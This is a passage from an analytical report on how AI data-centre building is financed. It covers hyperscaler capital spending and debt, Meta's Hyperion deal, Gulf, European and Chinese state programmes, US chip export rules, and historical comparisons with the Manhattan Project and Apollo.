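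| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

The 2027 figures are the least certain. No company had published a formal forecast for that year by June 2026, so Wachter and Wachter based their estimates on signed contracts, leases and production plans. Amazon's $285 billion, for example, depends partly on capacity it has promised to OpenAI and Anthropic, which must pay for it out of future revenue.

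The shares of GDP are rough because they divide the companies' worldwide spending by US GDP. The totals also include some spending that has little to do with AI. In the third quarter of 2026, only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capital spending went to AWS, its cloud business.

The five companies' capital spending is now far above its earlier trend. They spent about $97 billion in 2020, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a study of how companies pay for AI data centres. Their spending grew about 16% a year from 2020 to 2023. At that rate it would have reached about $230 billion in 2026, less than a third of what they are spending.

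Spending was still accelerating in the latest results. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent 71% more than a year earlier, according to testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, up 84%, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, at least $80 billion more than they planned in January but about the same as they planned in July. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a total of $1 trillion, close to Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $985 billion for the same companies.

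Published totals differ mainly because they cover different companies and different years. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts 2026 spending by five companies at up to $828 billion, $88 billion above the top of the four-company range. Oracle could account for the whole gap. Its financial year ends in May, so calendar 2026 includes five months at Wachter and Wachter's lower figure of $65 billion a year and seven months at their higher figure of $105 billion a year, for a total of $88 billion.

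Smaller builders add to these totals. Wachter and Wachter count $38 billion of capital spending in 2025 by xAI and four specialised AI cloud companies, including CoreWeave.

Total capex doubled in a year, but it is still growing more slowly than the cost of the largest training runs, which has risen 3.5× a year. Training costs can keep growing that fast only if they take up a larger share of what the hyperscalers build.

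### When cash from operations falls short

Van Nieuwerburgh expects that in 2026, for the first time, the five companies' capital spending will exceed their combined operating cash flow, which is the cash their businesses bring in after running costs.

Free cash flow is the operating cash flow left after capex. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. The 12-month total fell by $88 billion in the last quarter, and another fall of that size would make it negative by the end of 2026.

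A very profitable company can still spend more cash than its operations bring in, as Alphabet did in the third quarter of 2026. Its cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). It made a profit of $26.2 billion, but its capital spending was $51.4 billion, or 121% of its operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

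The difference between Alphabet's profit and its cash flow is mostly due to timing. Alphabet pays for a server at once, but it says its servers generally last six years, so it deducts only about a sixth of the price from profit each year. If the servers become obsolete sooner, later profits will be lower. Wachter and Wachter assume a life of four years for AI equipment. Some of Alphabet's cash shortfall also came from unusual spending on a European Commission fine and on inventory for the TPU systems it sells to other companies.

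Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its forecast. If its operating cash flow stays at about $42 billion, it will be $21 billion to $31 billion short. In the third quarter, it raised roughly enough to cover this by selling $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares.

In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, predicted this shift towards borrowing in *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026). They expected a rapidly growing share of the debt to come from private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. They thought the risks to financial stability were moderate, but warned that the boom depends on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. Share prices had also risen far more than the pricing of AI companies'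 debt seemed to justify.

The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the hyperscalers' new computing capacity would cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with outside investors providing more than half. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the bank expected about $800 billion to come from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from loans repackaged as securities. The overall estimate already looks low, because capex of $381 billion in 2025, $828 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027 would leave only $600 billion for 2028.

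The five companies would also find it hard to cut spending quickly. They have committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy, according to a Bloomberg count covered in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is more than three and a half times their 2026 capex. Alphabet alone has $924 billion of purchase commitments, as well as $152 billion of leases that have not yet started and other obligations.

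### How Meta financed Hyperion

Hyperion, a data-centre campus that Meta is developing in Louisiana, is the best-documented case of a hyperscaler building with other people's money. It is planned to have about 2 gigawatts of capacity, at a cost of around $30 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how the deal works:

1. Meta was the sole owner at first. It sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion and kept 20%.
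2. In October 2025 their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion by selling bonds. The rating agency S&P gave the bonds an A+ rating, one notch below Meta's own.
3. Meta will rent the whole campus under five successive four-year leases, from 2029 until the bonds mature in 2049. Its rent will repay the bondholders.
4. At the end of each lease, Meta can give up all or part of the campus. The venture then puts that part up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum.

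Lenders want steady payments for 20 years, while Meta wants to be able to leave if its needs change, and the guarantee reconciles the two. Meta pays for this flexibility through higher interest. The bonds yield 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own debt, which adds more than $5 billion of interest over their life. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the extra cost is worth it to Meta because the deal keeps debt off its balance sheet. Investors value Meta like a fast-growing software company, and they might value it less if it looked like an infrastructure business.

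Meta will owe either the future rent or the guarantee, but it records neither as a liability. The rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets. It warned that the reported commitments may understate the economic risk.

The main danger is that these projects are funded mostly by debt. Debt covers 90% of Hyperion's value, compared with 25% for Meta as a whole at the end of 2025, based on the book value of its equity. A 10% fall in such a project's cash flow could wipe out the owners' stake, and a larger fall would start to hurt lenders, according to 许's summary of Van Nieuwerburgh's interview with the Brookings Institution, in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*. Companies have already issued about $1.4 trillion of debt through similar structures, and banks hold roughly half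 of it. If a few large projects failed, banks might lend less to the others.

Hyperion's $30 billion probably doesn't include most of the computers. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, made up of $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for IT equipment. At the same rates, a 2-gigawatt campus would cost $26 billion for buildings and power and $56 billion for IT equipment.

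Deals of this kind can therefore stretch a budget only by a limited amount. If outside lenders paid 90% of the cost of buildings and power at every new site, a hyperscaler would still have to fund just over 70% of the total upfront cost. The same money would build about 1.4 times as much, a one-time gain of half a doubling. To build much more than that, hyperscalers would have to borrow against the chips too, as Anthropic's financiers did, but chips lose value faster than buildings.

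### The AI boom and the railroads

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that American AI infrastructure will require $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. This would be a larger share of GDP than any of the earlier American building booms in the comparison. The railroad and telecoms figures below are from EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), and the others are from 许.

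| Building boom | Average investment, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Canals | 0.66% |
| Railroads, 1870–1890 | 2.24% |
| Electrification | about 0.5% |
| Interstate highways | about 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 1.10% |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.63% |

These historical figures are uncertain. In a March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put electrification at 1.1%, highways at 1.6% and telecoms at 0.8%, while the projection for AI was 2.8%. Van Nieuwerburgh has also said that the historical estimates use different methods and that the railroad figure may be too low because it omits locomotives and rolling stock.

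Leaving trains out of the railroad figure matters because chips are more like locomotives than track. About two thirds of the projected AI spending is for IT equipment. Without that equipment, AI investment would average about 1.2% of GDP, roughly half the railroad figure. If both figures included equipment, railroad investment would be larger only if trains had cost more than 60% as much as the rest of the railroad investment.

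The AI figure is also a projection, whereas the others describe past booms. In Van Nieuwerburgh's central case, 183 gigawatts of new American capacity would be operating by 2032 and another 117 gigawatts would follow later. The remaining 227 gigawatts, or 43% of the pipeline, would never be finished. The result is less sensitive to economic growth. According to 许, AI investment would still average about 3% of GDP if real GDP grew 4% a year.

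Governments paid for most of the interstate highways, so the railroads and telecoms are better guides to what private investors will fund. Wachter and Wachter put telecoms investment at about 1.5% of GDP at its peak. As a share of GDP, the hyperscalers' spending in 2026 is well above that and slightly above the railroads' average, although some of it is outside the United States. There is little historical evidence of how much more private investors would fund.

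### What the companies must be expecting

The spending itself is a clue to how much the companies expect AI to earn. Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI would have to become for the investment to break even. They describe the AI sector's output, Y, with a standard formula:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

Here K is the sector's capital (its chips and buildings), z is its productivity and α is one third. Each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the one before, so companies invest until another dollar would only just cover its cost. In this model, the capital they want rises in proportion to productivity, so if they want twice as much, they must think productivity has doubled.

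The next step is to work out how much capital they want. Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion of capex in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies had $620 billion of capital before the boom. From 2024 to 2027 they are set to spend $2,452 billion. That money has to replace a quarter of the old stock in the first year, raise the stock to x times its old size, and replace a quarter of the new stock in each of the next three years:

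2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25x)

Solving for x gives 2.7, so the companies are investing as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive. Raising the 2026 figure to $828 billion increases x only to 2.8. The assumption about 2022 spending matters more. If only half of that spending was for AI and the other half continued unchanged, x would be about 4.4.

The calculation's main assumption is that the companies, as a group, are not wasting their money. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the investment might be a bubble. The same method would have found a large expected gain in productivity during the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies built far more capacity than customers then needed. The calculation is therefore evidence of what managers believe, which could be wrong.

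The companies could also overinvest even if they are right about the technology, because their plans can't all succeed if each expects to win most of the market. Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company and find the required gains range from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. This suggests every company has high expectations, but it doesn't show that the market is big enough for all of them.

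There is little outside evidence so far for the gain that the companies seem to expect from AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity still appears small. The gain within the AI sector could still be large, because the sector produced only about 3% of output before the boom. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the gain that the companies seem to expect would add a total of just 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030.

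In the model, if AI productivity doesn't jump again, the companies will eventually need only to replace old equipment, which would cost about $440 billion in 2031, 60% less than the estimate for 2027. One more jump of the same size would raise the replacement cost to about $1.2 trillion a year, and two would raise it to $3.2 trillion. Wachter and Wachter give zero, one and two jumps probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, but these rest on an assumed even chance of a jump in each of two years.

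### How many more doublings?

A rough calculation of what further doublings would require starts from 2026 capex of $828 billion and operating cash flow of $800 billion. It assumes that GDP grows 3% a year, that the companies put all their cash into capex, and that cash flow grows 20% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Doublings after 2026 | Yearly capex | Share of US GDP in 2028 | Outside money needed that year, if reached by 2028 | If reached by 2030 |
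|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.7 trillion | 5% | $0.5 trillion | almost none |
| 2 | $3.3 trillion | 10% | $2.2 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 3 | $6.6 trillion | 20% | $5.5 trillion | $5.0 trillion |

One more doubling of capital spending looks affordable. The estimate for 2027 is already 1.3 times the 2026 figure, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Even if the doubling came by 2028, the companies could probably raise the $500 billion of outside money, since they still have fairly little debt.

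A second doubling by 2028 would require more new money in one year than the roughly $2 trillion the American government borrows annually to cover its deficit. If the doubling were spread out to 2030, the companies would still need $1.7 trillion in that year. Either amount is more than the roughly $1.5 trillion of outside money that Morgan Stanley's figures imply for the four years from 2025 to 2028 combined.

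The optimistic case depends on revenue. According to *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026), the projected American buildout would need to bring in $3.7 trillion a year within six years to earn a 10% return. That is about 9% of GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic now take in a combined $108 billion a year or so. To provide all of the $3.7 trillion themselves, they would need to grow their revenue 1.8× a year for six years. OpenAI's revenue has recently grown faster than that, and its forecast to 2030 implies almost the same rate. The hyperscalers also earn money from other cloud customers and from their AI products. If revenue keeps growing this fast, lenders could plausibly support two doublings by about 2030. In Van Nieuwerburgh's view, higher interest rates have not deterred the companies so far.

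A sceptic would expect spending to less than double and to peak in 2027 or soon after. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that fears about capex helped to wipe $1 trillion from the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, in late October 2026. Shareholders could force companies to slow down long before lenders refuse them credit. Van Nieuwerburgh expects overcapacity "sooner or later", followed by a collapse in prices, as in other property cycles. Even in Wachter and Wachter's model, where spending climbs to about $1.7 trillion in 2028, it falls by more than half the next year if productivity doesn't jump again.

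The hyperscalers' capex seems likely to double once more if AI revenue keeps growing, and could double twice if that revenue grows about as fast as OpenAI forecasts. A third doubling would take capex above the $5.5 trillion that all American businesses and households put into private fixed investment in 2026, so private investors almost certainly could not fund it this decade. The most the hyperscalers could spend is therefore about two to four times what they spend now. If training's share of capex stayed constant, even a fourfold increase would cover only 1.1 years of growth in training costs at the recent rate of 3.5× a year.

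## State money from the Gulf, Europe and China

A state might be able to raise spending on AI compute further than private investors can, because it can tax, borrow cheaply and wait years for a return. The Gulf monarchies, the European Union and China have all announced large AI building programmes since early 2025. So far, the Gulf and Europe have spent much less than the American companies. China plans to spend much more, but it can't buy enough good chips.

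### The Gulf: quick to invest, slower to build

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority each manage roughly a trillion dollars. If the hyperscalers doubled their capex twice by 2028, they would need $2.2 trillion of outside money that year, about as much as the two funds hold combined. The funds could supply only part of that, because most of their wealth is in shares, property and domestic projects that would take years to sell.

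The quickest way for Gulf states to put money into AI is to buy shares in the labs. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that helped found Stargate, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In November 2026, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a new OpenAI funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Even if they provided the whole amount and OpenAI spent it all on compute, it would cover only five to seven months of its compute bill.

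Building data centres in the Gulf has taken longer. In May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Its first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In late October 2026, more than 17 months after the announcement, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) described those 200 megawatts as still to come. By comparison, xAI went from clearing land to running 239 megawatts of computers at Colossus 2 in less than eight months.

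The first 200-megawatt stage of the Abu Dhabi site will have the equivalent of 170,000 to 235,000 H100s, or 11% to 16% of Colossus 2's current size, if it fits as much computing power into each megawatt as Colossus 2 did in June. The range depends on whether the 200 megawatts include cooling.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) also needed American permission to buy Nvidia's chips. In return, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres, so some of its money is paying for computing power in the United States.

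War has since made the project riskier. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that the first phase will probably continue with extra protection, while the other 4 gigawatts will probably be spread around the country, partly underground. Training one model across scattered sites is harder than training it on a single campus. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full 5 gigawatts could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

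Saudi Arabia's plans are as large, but less of the money is in place. Humain, an AI company backed by the Public Investment Fund, plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity. It hopes to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, as the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At Stargate UAE's price, 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion. Even if Humain borrowed nine dollars for every dollar it raised, as Meta's partners did for Hyperion, it would have $25 billion, which would pay for less than one gigawatt. Humain's search for outside investors suggests that the Saudi state doesn't want to pay for everything itself.

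### Europe: mostly hoped-for money

In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, most of it private. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven of them, at a total cost of about €30 billion. The EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion and private investors the other €20 billion, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026).

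Only a small part of the advertised €10 billion in public funding is firm. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, and member states must at least match it. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments have not yet agreed. If member states match the full €5 billion, public funding will reach €10 billion. The committed €1 billion and an equal match would total about $2.3 billion, roughly what OpenAI spends on compute in 17 days.

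Public money also comes late. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU and member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running but will not pay for construction, so the companies that build it must raise the money first. The EU's promise covers at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. If member states match it exactly, public buyers will cover about a third.

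This resembles the leases behind Anthropic's loans, since a promise of future payments makes borrowing easier. But the builders still have to find customers for the rest of the capacity. The rules allow American hyperscalers to be among the main customers, so some of the computing power may go to companies that Europe is trying to depend on less.

Bidding for the EU's AI gigafactories has been slow. In October, the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). That alone is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit large bids at the last moment. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, later extended one part of the competition to February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for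 tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The other part now closes on 30 December, to give bidders more time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

The sites should start operating within 18 months of winners being selected in early 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). If that schedule holds, the first chips will be running in the second half of 2028, about three and a half years after InvestAI was announced, which is longer than xAI took to build both of its Memphis sites.

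Even if Europe completes all seven gigafactories, they will not be large by American standards. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes a plan for four sites with at least 75,000 chips each and three with at least 100,000, for a total of at least 600,000. If each chip is worth two and a half H100s, like the first chips at Colossus 2, all seven sites together will match Colossus 2 as it is now. Chips will be faster by 2028, but the largest single site will also have grown. At the recent rate of 3.3× a year, it would be more than six times as large as Colossus 2 is today.

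### China: plenty of money, too few chips

China's plans are much bigger. Its third national chip fund, created in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, according to *Intelligence Portal* (2026), a website that tracks the Chinese chip industry. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan. Both funds invest in companies, and most of the chip fund's money goes into making chips, so that money takes several years to add computing power.

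In June 2026, Chinese government agencies were drafting a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on a national network of computing hubs, according to *China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out* (The Business Times, 2026). *China plans $295B AI data center buildout* (Virata, 2026) describes the money as state-backed. In July, China's economic planning agency said it expected 4 trillion yuan of investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030 (Xinhua, *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan*, 2026). The agency expects most of that investment to come from companies, and the 2 trillion yuan may be part of it.

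The table spreads each sum evenly over five years, the period of China's plan, to compare it with OpenAI's compute bill of about $50 billion and Amazon's planned capital spending of $200 billion in 2026. The European figures use the exchange rate in ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

| Programme | Total | A year, over five years | Share of OpenAI's bill | Share of Amazon's capex |
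|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first gigawatt | $30 billion | $6 billion | 12% | 3% |
| Whole Abu Dhabi campus, at the same price | $150 billion | $30 billion | 60% | 15% |
| European gigafactories, public money | $11 billion | $2.3 billion | 5% | 1% |
| European gigafactories, all money | $34 billion | $6.8 billion | 14% | 3% |
| China's third chip fund | $47 billion | $9.4 billion | 19% | 5% |
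| China's state-backed hubs | $295 billion | $59 billion | 118% | 30% |
| All Chinese computing networks | $589 billion | $118 billion | 236% | 59% |

Only China's two largest programmes exceed OpenAI's spending on compute, and no programme matches Amazon's capital expenditure. Chinese technology companies also spend less than American ones. In February 2025, Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan over three years, or nearly $19 billion a year.

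China's spending suggests that money alone is not sufficient. Its $118 billion a year could buy about three sites like Colossus 2 every year, at the $36 billion that Colossus 2 had cost by June 2026. But the data centre that the technology company Huawei runs at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is far smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, which is 7% of what Colossus 2 had in June and 5.5% of its capacity in November. It is also about half a percent of the world total of 15 million H100-equivalents that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January.

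If Huawei used all of Horinger to train one model for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, the site would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a little over half of Grok 4's training compute, and about 6% of what a frontier model would use in late 2026 if training compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4.

Construction has been slow as well. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later with the equivalent of only 19,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 by early 2028, growth of about 1.4× a year. It also assumes that about a quarter of the server space is empty, based on reported occupancy in the area. This is consistent with a chip shortage, but weak demand could have the same effect.

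Horinger uses about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same computing power, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that it also costs about two and a half times as much, at $79,000 per H100-equivalent instead of $32,000. But both estimates work out to $38 million per megawatt, which suggests that Epoch AI used the same price per megawatt for each site. The cost gap may therefore only reflect the difference in power use.

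There is better evidence that price is not the main problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip was a third as fast as Nvidia's H100 but cost a third as much. Chinese chips have been competitive on cost but available only in smaller quantities.

American export controls are a large part of the reason. They keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and restrict the equipment that Chinese factories need to make their own. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the newer 910C. If a 910C is worth 60% of an H100, according to *Intelligence Portal*, and each of the other chips is worth a third, the 2025 total equals about 440,000 H100s. Nvidia sold slightly more than that in the last three months of 2023.

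One reason to expect faster growth is that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, uses only a small part of its capacity for AI chips. It makes more phone processors because these are smaller and easier to produce without defects. A determined government could pay SMIC to switch to AI chips.

But AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. As Chinese production grows, that ratio should fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times.

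Multiplying the two gaps gives Nvidia an estimated 200 times Huawei's total output of computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei hopes to make up for its slower processors by stacking their circuits in layers, but the first Ascend chip made this way is not due until 2030.

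Based on these figures, investment in memory factories should help China to close one gap within two years. The other gap keeps growing because China can't buy the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

American policy can change China's access to AI chips much faster than a new factory can. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, partly out of concern that Huawei was catching up. The H200 was the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever cleared for China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that Huawei is in fact falling further behind.

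### Closing the overseas route

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres outside China, which the controls on shipments did not prevent. In November 2026, the United States moved to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

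The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main terms:

- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule applies anywhere in the world.
- Computing power is significant above a total processing performance of 12 million. This score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation.
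- Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them.
- Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Without one, they may face restrictions on future chip purchases.

An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. That many chips, running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

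The rule also adds licence requirements for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. It restores earlier requirements for a group of countries that includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so Gulf states will also need American licences for future chips.

Chinese developers expect the rule to slow them down. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, thinks the gap between releases could grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI might have to delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

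These forecasts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's assumes a complete loss of access. Z.AI's model was running late partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. A company that can't rely as much on distillation needs more computing power of its own, so the two restrictions make each other worse.

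The chips that Chinese companies stop renting will still be available to others. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun approaching American customers to replace the Chinese demand they expect to lose.

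## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Second World War

The state programmes announced since early 2025 are small next to what governments have spent in emergencies. During the Second World War, the United States built the atomic bomb and raised its military spending from under 2% of GDP to well over a third. In the 1960s it landed astronauts on the Moon. People who propose a crash programme for AI are often thinking of one of these efforts. The budgets for these efforts are evidence of how quickly a rich state can raise spending and how long it then has to wait for results.

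### The Manhattan Project: from $6,000 to $100 million a month

*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history, reports that the American government first paid for uranium research in February 1940, when it spent $6,000, and that by the middle of 1944 the project to build an atomic bomb cost $100 million a month.

| Date | Sum | What the sum was for |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | First payment |
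| May 1941 | $350,000 | Proposed research, mostly on early reactors |
| Late 1941 | $80–130 million | Estimate for developing a bomb |
| December 1941 | $400,000 | One grant, for separating uranium with magnets |
| Mid-1942 | about $85 million | Proposed budget for 1943 |
| December 1942 | $500 million | Plan that President Roosevelt approved |
| Mid-1944 | $100 million a month | Actual spending |
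| March 1945 | $1.49 billion | Total spent so far |
| December 1945 | $1.89 billion | Total spent so far |

The first two estimates from 1941 are from *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research. The March 1945 total is from *Atomic Fission Bombs* (1945), a secret memo to the Secretary of War by Groves, the general who ran the project. The final total is from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

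Much of the growth in the Manhattan Project's spending came from discovering what the job would cost. When Leslie Groves took over in September 1942, the Army expected the whole project to cost less than $100 million. That was less than the Army spent on construction in a normal week, as Groves recalled in a memoir excerpted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives an early estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and a final bill of $2.2 billion to 1946, 15 times as much.

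The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. Spending grew about 16× a year from the first $6,000 to the mid-1944 rate, but almost any programme grows fast from a base that small. The 1943 budget is a better starting point. If it covered the fiscal year from July 1942 to June 1943, the annual rate of spending rose 14-fold in the year and a half from the middle of that fiscal year to mid-1944, or nearly 6× a year, though this compares a plan with actual spending.

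The Congressional Research Service puts the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending. It dates the peak to 1946, while Brookings dates it to 1944. The earlier date fits these figures much better, because together they imply that federal spending was about 40% of GDP, as it was in 1944. By 1946 it had fallen to 25%. A chart of monthly expenses in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* also peaks around 1944.

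Wellerstein (2013) calculated in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80% of the project's money went to the plants that made the explosive materials, uranium-235 and plutonium. Only 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and another 4% went to other research and development. Divided another way, 73% of the money went to building and equipping sites and 27% to running them.

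Some of this spending was insurance against failure. In December 1942 the project's leaders chose to build three major plants, each using a different method, because they thought at least one would fail. Two plants separated uranium, at a cost of $512 million and $478 million, and the third made plutonium for $390 million. All three methods worked, but managers had also skipped the usual small trial plants and started on full-scale ones, which led to repeated shutdowns once the plants were running. DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium plant, began design work the day before physicists in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction.

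The first bomb exploded in a test on 16 July 1945, two and a half years after Roosevelt approved the $500 million plan. If the project spent $100 million a month from mid-1944 to March 1945, it had spent half of its eventual $1.89 billion by about October 1944, nearly two years after the approval and nine months before the test.

Spending then fell just as output was about to rise. If the totals for March and December 1945 count the same things, spending between them averaged about $44 million a month, less than half the earlier pace. Groves expected to have a plutonium bomb ready every ten days from late August. The number of bombs at the end of the war therefore understates what the money had bought, since the plants could keep producing.

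### Apollo: eight years to the Moon

Congress agreed to fund the Apollo programme in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human into space. NASA spent about $0.7 billion in fiscal year 1961, $1.3 billion in 1962 and $2.6 billion in 1963. Spending peaked at about $5.9 billion in 1966, eight times the 1961 level, or growth of 1.5× a year.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts NASA's peak spending at about 0.8% of GDP. Apollo received $3.0 billion that year, which was 0.4% of GDP according to the Congressional Research Service, the same share as the Manhattan Project. The Service's figure for all of NASA, $4.5 billion, would be only 0.6% of GDP, so it probably leaves out part of the agency's spending.

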